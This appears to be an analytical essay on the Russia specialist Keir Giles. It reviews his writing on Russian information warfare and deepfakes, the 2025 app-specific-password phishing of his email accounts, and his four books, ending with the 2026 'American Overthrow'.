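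The paper differed from Giles's 2016 account, in which he wrote that Ukraine's own information efforts could appear "crude, clumsy and counter-productive" and warned NATO members that they might lose internet access in a war. By 2023 he was describing a Ukrainian state that still largely functioned online under daily attack. He kept his warning to NATO because Ukraine had advantages that other countries may lack. Its defenders knew Russia's language and doctrine, and companies gave it services free or at a price that friendly governments subsidised. Those companies could refuse to help the next country attacked, or charge it the full cost.

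Giles also wrote that Russia had suffered local defeats but strategically "has not to date lost the information war". His evidence was that fear of escalation had limited arms deliveries to Ukraine, and that many governments outside Europe and North America remained ambivalent about the war. Both are true, but governments can fear a nuclear power or want to stay neutral without Russian persuasion. CNA (2023), an American research organisation, found early signs that Russia's efforts to undermine support for Ukraine had been less effective than the direst predictions had suggested. It added that, more than a year and a half into the war, experts still disagreed on how to assess the evidence.

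### Deepfakes and the invented Katie Jones

In November 2015 the Riga centre had published Giles's *The Next Phase of Russian Information Warfare*, which described Russian methods as constantly changing. The *Handbook* took up one of its themes, false messages sent to specific people that appear to come from sources they trust. Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa (2019) studied a new way of producing such deceptions for the same centre in *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns*. A deepfake is audio, video or an image that machine learning has made or altered to show something that did not happen. The usual method at the time was to train two neural networks together, in which one produced fakes and the other classified them as real or fake, until the results were convincing.

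The study starts with Katie Jones, a fictitious researcher at a Washington policy institute who appeared on LinkedIn in March 2019 with a computer-generated photograph. Fifty-two people accepted her invitations to connect, including a former American defence attaché in Moscow. The Associated Press interviewed more than 40 of them, and none admitted receiving a message from her. Nobody found out who had created her or why. The case shows that a generated face could get past well-informed people, but not that it influenced them.

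In 2019, Giles and his co-authors were less worried than many commentators about fake videos of politicians. They argued that the public already knew about deepfakes and that simple editing could discredit someone just as well, as in a doctored video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. They were more worried about a general loss of trust, in which people would doubt that an online contact was real and politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Voice imitation was already a practical problem, as the security company Symantec had reported three frauds in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice, each costing the victim millions of dollars.

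The three authors' boldest forecast was that machines would take over "all but the most sophisticated interactions" in text, which would let a campaign invent an entire public at little cost. Russia had needed human trolls because earlier automated systems could not argue convincingly. The authors also thought text systems would be the first to adapt to a target's emotional state. Six years later, Giles received a series of skilfully written messages that may have involved such a system.

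### The attack on his email, May to June 2025

Giles was used to hostile attention. In the *Handbook* he mentions repeatedly having to explain to interviewers why pro-Russian emails and tweets were suddenly flooding their live programmes. The attackers in 2025 were much more patient. After Giles asked for help, Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025) reconstructed the attack in *Same Sea, New Phish* for Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society.

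On 22 May "Claudie S. Weber", supposedly of the US State Department, invited Giles to a consultation, a normal request in his work. The email came from a Gmail account but was copied to four State Department addresses, including one in Weber's name. Citizen Lab found no evidence that she existed and thought the addresses were probably invented too. The department's server seems to accept mail for any address, so no error message came back to warn him.

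Giles replied that the date might not suit him. The attacker did not press him, but suggested that he register for a State Department platform so he could take part in future, and sent an official-looking PDF with instructions. These told him to create an "app-specific password" in his Google account and send it to his contact. Google provides these 16-character passwords for older programs that cannot handle its second login check, and anyone who has one can get into the account without that check. The instructions told Giles to name the password "ms.state.gov", as if he were connecting to a government system, but the name was only a label that he alone could see.

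The conversation ran to more than ten exchanges. When Giles completed the steps with an account other than those the attacker apparently wanted, "Weber" said that her IT team needed screenshots to solve the problem. He eventually handed over passwords for several accounts. On 4 June someone tried to log in with one of them. Google later discovered the attack, locked the accounts and disabled the attacker's address.

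In *What's in an ASP?*, written for Google, Roncone and Shields (2025) attributed the attack to a group that the company calls UNC6293 and believes is probably sponsored by the Russian state. They linked the group to APT29, the hackers whom Western governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service, but only with "low confidence".

Scott-Railton and colleagues noticed that the messages were fluent but "somewhat generic in tone", and raised the possibility that a large language model had helped write them. Style is weak evidence of this, since a careful person can write the same way. Much of the deception also depended on the copied addresses, the forged document and the slow pace. If the attacker did use a model, the case fits the 2019 forecast fairly well, because the model would have supplied good English while a person probably still directed the long and delicate conversation.

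In an interview for The Record's *Takeover of British Russia expert’s email accounts used novel phishing tactic*, Giles called the effort "a compliment and an endorsement", but he was angry with Google. He compared its security to strong locks on a front door beside an open window. Google answered that there was "no vulnerability" and that people should guard these passwords like any others. The feature had worked as designed, but Citizen Lab still recommended a clearer warning on the page where users create the passwords.

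He expected the thieves to use his messages in a "hack-forge-dump attack", in which they would mix forgeries with genuine emails and publish them through a proxy organisation. Citizen Lab also thought this likely. Neither its report nor Google's, updated on 10 July 2025, mentions a leak, but both appeared within weeks of the theft. Google said in the update that the hackers had created new accounts and were writing again to people who had answered them before.

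## Four books for general readers, 2019 to 2026

By the time of the email attack, Giles had written three books for the general public, and he published a fourth in September 2026. He told UN Today that he also writes long, detailed briefs for specialists and single-page summaries for busy decision makers. The American security analyst Joshua Huminski called the first three books a trilogy of "increasingly forceful books on Russia" in his review of the third for the Diplomatic Courier.

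### Moscow Rules

In *Moscow Rules*, Giles (2019) asks why Russia's leaders feel they have no choice but to challenge and attack the West. He compares Russian history with the country's present conduct. He concludes that the conflict comes from lasting features of how Russia sees its place in the world, so clearing up misunderstandings will not end it.

*Bear with a sore head* (Stuttaford, 2019) summarises Giles's argument. Westerners take Russia for a member of the European family because part of it lies in Europe, most Russians look like white Europeans, and Russian politicians use familiar political words, though often with other meanings. Westerners also notice the Westernised intelligentsia, whose opinions are not typical of the country. Giles argues that the Russian state believes in its own special destiny and regards a Western gain as a Russian loss. Other nations have also believed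 in their own destiny, but Western Europe has largely given up that belief.

Giles explains, for example, that when Russia's leaders demand "respect", they want other countries to fear Russia as well as esteem it, and to accept its right to control its neighbours. A Western negotiator who hears only a request for courtesy may think a summit will satisfy these leaders. Barack Obama's description of Russia as a "regional power" offended them because it denied Russia the standing they wanted.

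Giles writes that Putin is "enacting, rather than inventing" these ambitions, which ordinary Russians share. He argues, as he had told MPs, that only Russia's capabilities have changed. He therefore expects a new president to change little. He advises Western governments to decide which Russian behaviour is unacceptable and enforce those limits instead of trying to "reset" relations. This would take unity and more military spending. In 2019 he presented this approach as a way to avoid a deeper conflict.

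One objection is that the book treats Russia as unchanging and explains its policy by national character. Giles expected this, writing that liberal, educated Westerners "rebel against national stereotypes" and so reject explanations based on one culture's view of the world. That may be why some readers dislike his argument, but it does not show that they are wrong.

Russian history is a better test, because some leaders behaved differently. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had the military capability that Russia lacked in the 1990s, with hundreds of thousands of soldiers in eastern Europe, yet he let the communist governments there fall. Soviet troops did kill civilians in Tbilisi and Vilnius while he was in power, so his example does not refute everything Giles says about Moscow and its neighbours, but it does show that it mattered who was in charge.

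The effect of Western policy is harder to judge. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that the West had caused the crisis in Ukraine, chiefly by enlarging NATO. Finland's accession in 2023 counts against this, because it more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia, yet Russia moved troops away from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine. But NATO may have made matters worse in 2008, when it promised Ukraine and Georgia membership without a date or any protection in the meantime. If Russia had the ambitions Giles describes, that promise would have given it a reason to act before the two countries joined.

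Reviewers mostly agreed with the book. Erkki Bahovski, in ICDS's *Balancing Russia's History and Politics* (2019), recommended it to Western leaders, and the reviewer for Wavell Room, a British military site, thought in a review titled *Moscow Rules* that Giles could not have timed it better. Stuttaford mainly complained that Giles had been too mild about Western Europe's "quasi-religious faith" in progress. After 2022 an academic reviewer in Prague observed, in *Keir Giles, Moscow Rules*, that Western governments had changed their minds about Russia because the invasion of Ukraine forced them to, not because of any new analysis.

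### Russia's War on Everybody

*Russia's War on Everybody* (2022) describes what Russia's hostility means for people outside governments and armies, and tells the stories of some of its victims. Giles most wants to refute the belief that Russian and Western interests must align "at some deep level", a phrase quoted by Robert Zubrin, an American aerospace engineer, in his review for Kyiv Post. As in his evidence to MPs, Giles argues that Russia's leaders think they are already at war with the West and welcome anything that harms it. Anyone in the West can therefore become a target, and Russia's methods include sabotage, assassination, cybercrime and buying British property.

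In October 2014, for example, an explosion at an ammunition depot in Czechia killed two workers. People took it for an accident until 2021, when the Czech government blamed Russian military intelligence.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, affects many more people. Zubrin says that over 75% of these attacks originate in Russia. He adopts Giles's view that nobody should distinguish between what the Russian government does and what criminals do for it. That is reasonable if the government ordered the attack, but many gangs rob foreigners for their own profit while the Russian police ignore them. The Russian state is still to blame for sheltering these gangs, but their crimes are not necessarily part of a campaign.

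The account of political interference raises a similar problem. According to Zubrin, Russian agitators worked on both sides of the Brexit debate because they wanted discord for its own sake. If so, neither result could have been a failure for Russia, so it is very hard to say how much the agitators achieved.

Giles wrote the book in 2021 and says he dedicated it to Putin for making his job easier. By the time it came out, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A year earlier, many readers might have found the idea of an undeclared Russian war on the West alarmist, but it was now much easier to defend. Zubrin warned of a "much larger slaughter" if Ukraine fell. Giles told UN Today that Russia's actions now showed its ambitions better than any analyst could explain them, but that it was still hard to convince people "before events occur rather than afterwards".

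The invasion strongly supported what Giles had written about Russia's ambitions, but it was not evidence of who had ordered a particular cyberattack or of how well covert campaigns work.

### Who Will Defend Europe?

*Who Will Defend Europe?* (2024) is about whether European countries could defend themselves if American support failed. Giles sent it to print in mid-2024, before the American presidential election.

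He begins with Russia's army, which had suffered 615,000 casualties in Ukraine by that October, according to Huminski. Many commentators no longer considered it a threat to anyone else. Giles argues that Russia was replacing its losses on land, that the war had hardly touched its air force, navy and nuclear weapons, and that the country could rebuild quickly once the fighting stopped.

The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2024) explains that Giles relied partly on off-the-record interviews with European defence and intelligence chiefs for his view of what might come next. They expected Russia to be preparing an attack on a European member of NATO within a few years. They see secret intelligence that Giles does not, but readers cannot check what they told him, and defence chiefs also have to argue for their budgets.

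Giles thought it highly likely that Russia would seize a small part of a NATO member's territory and dare the alliance to respond. If the allies did nothing, nobody would believe their promise to defend one another, and Russia would have defeated NATO without a large war.

Giles expected less American help whoever won the US presidential election. Donald Trump had said he would defend only allies that paid their share, and Kamala Harris would probably have prioritized China. Giles found most of western Europe unready, including Britain, where the Treasury had limited what the armed forces could do. He held up Finland and Poland as examples to follow. In a short review, *Who Will Defend Europe?* (2024), Pavel Baev of the Peace Research Institute Oslo quoted Giles's phrase "race against time". Baev thought a ceasefire in Ukraine could leave Europe much less time than the decade some people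 were counting on. He also said Giles had endured "accusations of alarmism" for years before mainstream politicians came to agree with him.

Huminski agreed that Europe should spend more but thought Giles "too dismissive of any alternative futures". He argued that if European policy can change, so can Russia's behaviour under pressure, and that deterrence itself requires some communication with the opponent.

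Giles is inconsistent about whether Russia could stop threatening Europe. Garrow (2025), in *Why Europe Needs to Take the Putin Threat More Seriously*, quotes him as saying that there are "simply no circumstances" in which it would do so, even under new leaders. Garrow also quotes him as saying that Russia will be a threat "until its imperial ambition is broken", which implies that the threat could end. The second statement fits the book better, because Giles wants a Russian defeat clear enough to make Russians reconsider their country's role. This is a large change from *Moscow Rules*, which aimed to manage differences with Russia.

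Since Giles wrote *Who Will Defend Europe?*, European governments have spent much more on defence. NATO's target was then 2% of national income, but in June 2025 its members agreed at The Hague to reach 5% by 2035, including 3.5% for core defence needs. Germany had already loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing to pay for defence. Britain, whose new government had ruled out an increase when the book appeared, promised 2.5% by 2027. In describing the November 2025 paperback, the publisher says Europe is "scrambling to rebuild its defences", although the subtitle still includes the phrase "a sleeping continent". But new money takes years to produce trained soldiers and ammunition, and 2035 is later than when the people Giles interviewed expected Russia to be ready.

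His warning about the United States has held up well. The US Army War College's summary of Driver (2026), in *Book Review*, describes the country as retreating "from its traditional role". American policy has been mixed, however. A Politico article of July 2026, reprinted in The Russian Reader's *Russian Greatness Derangement Syndrome*, reported that Trump's envoys had visited Russia several times to discuss ending the war in Ukraine, and that members of Congress were urging him to support severe new penalties on Russian entities. The "few years" forecast for an attack on a NATO member have not yet passed.

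### American Overthrow

Giles had been writing about Trump for some time. In *Russia's War on Everybody*, he called Moscow's "return on investment" from cultivating Trump "breathtaking", but left open whether Russian interference had mattered more than domestic politics in the 2016 election. Jankowicz (2026), in *Author Series*, reports that Giles began collecting evidence for a book nearly a decade ago.

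In *American Overthrow* (2026), Giles examines Trump's second presidency through "the prism of Kremlinology", the practice of trying to work out what the closed Soviet leadership was doing from the little that outsiders could see. He argues that the administration's actions serve Russia's aims, and that the United States is coming to resemble Russia and in some ways to outdo it. He starts with America's alliances and power abroad, then turns to its courts, treatment of facts and elections.

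Most of the evidence is a long list of public events. Dewhirst (2026), in *Martin Dewhirst reviews 'American Overthrow' by Keir Giles*, quotes many of them:

- In 2025 the State Department dismissed 1,300 officials, including analysts of Russia and Ukraine. A month later Trump met Putin in Anchorage without any expert on Russia present.
- The administration closed agencies that protected the country from foreign disinformation. Giles says this let Russia and others produce more of it, including AI-generated websites that imitate American news outlets.
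- It cut Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which broadcast news to people living under dictatorships.
- By April 2026 almost two-thirds of the world's countries had no American ambassador.

Giles then asks what members of the administration would have done differently if they "were consciously working for Russia" and wanted to hasten America's decline. This is his central question, and he implies that the answer is "not much".

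Even if that is right, it does not show that anyone was working for Russia. An action is evidence that someone is a Russian agent only if an agent would be more likely to take it than a person with other motives. A president who disliked alliances, distrusted career officials and wanted to spend less abroad might also have dismissed the analysts, cut the broadcasters and gone to Anchorage without experts. Incompetence, the subject of one of Giles's chapters, could explain some of the rest.

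Giles's view that Russia gains from anything that harms the West also makes it easy to find matches between American policy and Russia's aims, since any bad American policy would count as one.

One answer to the question is that people working for Russia would presumably not have sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, as the administration did in October 2025. They would presumably also not have pressed European governments to promise the military spending agreed at The Hague. Someone could reply that a clever agent would do these things as cover, but then no action could count against the theory.

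Dewhirst quotes a more specific claim, that Russian disinformation led Trump and other American decision-makers to keep repeating that Russia's victory in Ukraine was inevitable. To prove this, Giles would have to trace the idea from a Russian source to the people who repeated it, because they could have reached the same conclusion from reports of the fighting.

The journalist Luke Harding notes in This Is Europe's *What's really behind Trump's deference to Putin?* that Trump denies links with Russia. Trump has called the investigation of those links a "hoax" and a "witch hunt", descriptions that Corn sets out to rebut in *How Russia Won*. The special counsel Robert Mueller found in 2019 that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, but did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with the Russian government. The administration gives other reasons for its policies. It said the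 66 international organisations it left in January 2026 "no longer serve American interests", and it presents its talks with Putin as an effort to end the war. Harding, who has written two books on Trump and Russia, still calls the relationship a "mystery".

Dewhirst, who reviewed the book for the website Rights in Russia, liked it and admired Giles's earlier work. He objected to its statement that the Cold War ended in 1991, but thought the book then got "better and better", and he did not question its central inference. He had spent over a year asking for the names of the American experts on Russia whom Trump and his closest colleagues consulted, and nobody had given him one. This supports Giles's charge that the White House neglects expertise, but does not show that it takes orders from Moscow.

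Garrow had already made a sharper criticism in his review of the previous book. He thought Giles's "personal loathing for Trump" led him to accept distorted partisan journalism about Trump and Putin. Garrow did not say which reports he meant, but the criticism matters more for a book mainly about Trump.

The publisher, Hurst, also prints a dozen endorsements. Hurst chose the endorsers, who include Edward Lucas, who gave evidence to MPs beside Giles in 2014, so the endorsements are no guide to the book's reception. Fiona Hill, who worked on Trump's National Security Council from 2017 to 2019, suggests a more cautious reading in hers, calling the overthrow "Moscow inspired but Washington made". Americans could have copied Putin's methods without direction from him, and readers can check the resemblance without knowing anybody's secret motives. Hurst makes a bolder claim in its own summary,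 which refers to "Moscow's ideological capture of America's ruling elite".

### After the midterms

The book ends with the question of what would happen at the November 2026 midterm elections, "if they happen at all". Two weeks after the vote, when the American edition had just come out, Cuda (2026) published an interview with Giles, *‘A Cliffhanger Ending’*. Giles said that the elections had taken place and had been "something of a rebuke to the Republicans", and that an attempt to take control of voter rolls and the voting system had failed, partly because lower courts had resisted it. His worst case had not happened "yet", but he thought it was too early to say that American democracy was safe, with two years to go before the next presidential election.

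Giles considered some of the damage probably irreversible, especially the loss of allies' trust. He also named cancelled vaccination programmes and weaker food safety checks. These may do great harm, but they can be explained without a Russian plan. He said immigration officers with arrest quotas worked "in exactly the same way" as Stalin's secret police, the NKVD. But the NKVD's quotas in 1937 and 1938 included numbers of people to be shot, and it shot hundreds of thousands. The midterms show another limit to the comparison with Russia, where courts do not stop Putin from controlling elections.

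In *Moscow Rules*, Giles explained Russia to the West. By 2024 he was mainly criticising European governments for failing to arm, and in 2026 he was writing about the United States, using Russia as the standard of comparison. This change follows from his older argument that Russia's aims are fixed and only other countries' resistance can vary. But it has also taken him away from the open-source analysis of Russia in which he trained. American courts, congressional inquiries and a free press can investigate the country's leaders directly. Their findings are better evidence of whether anyone in Washington works for Moscow than similarities between the two governments.
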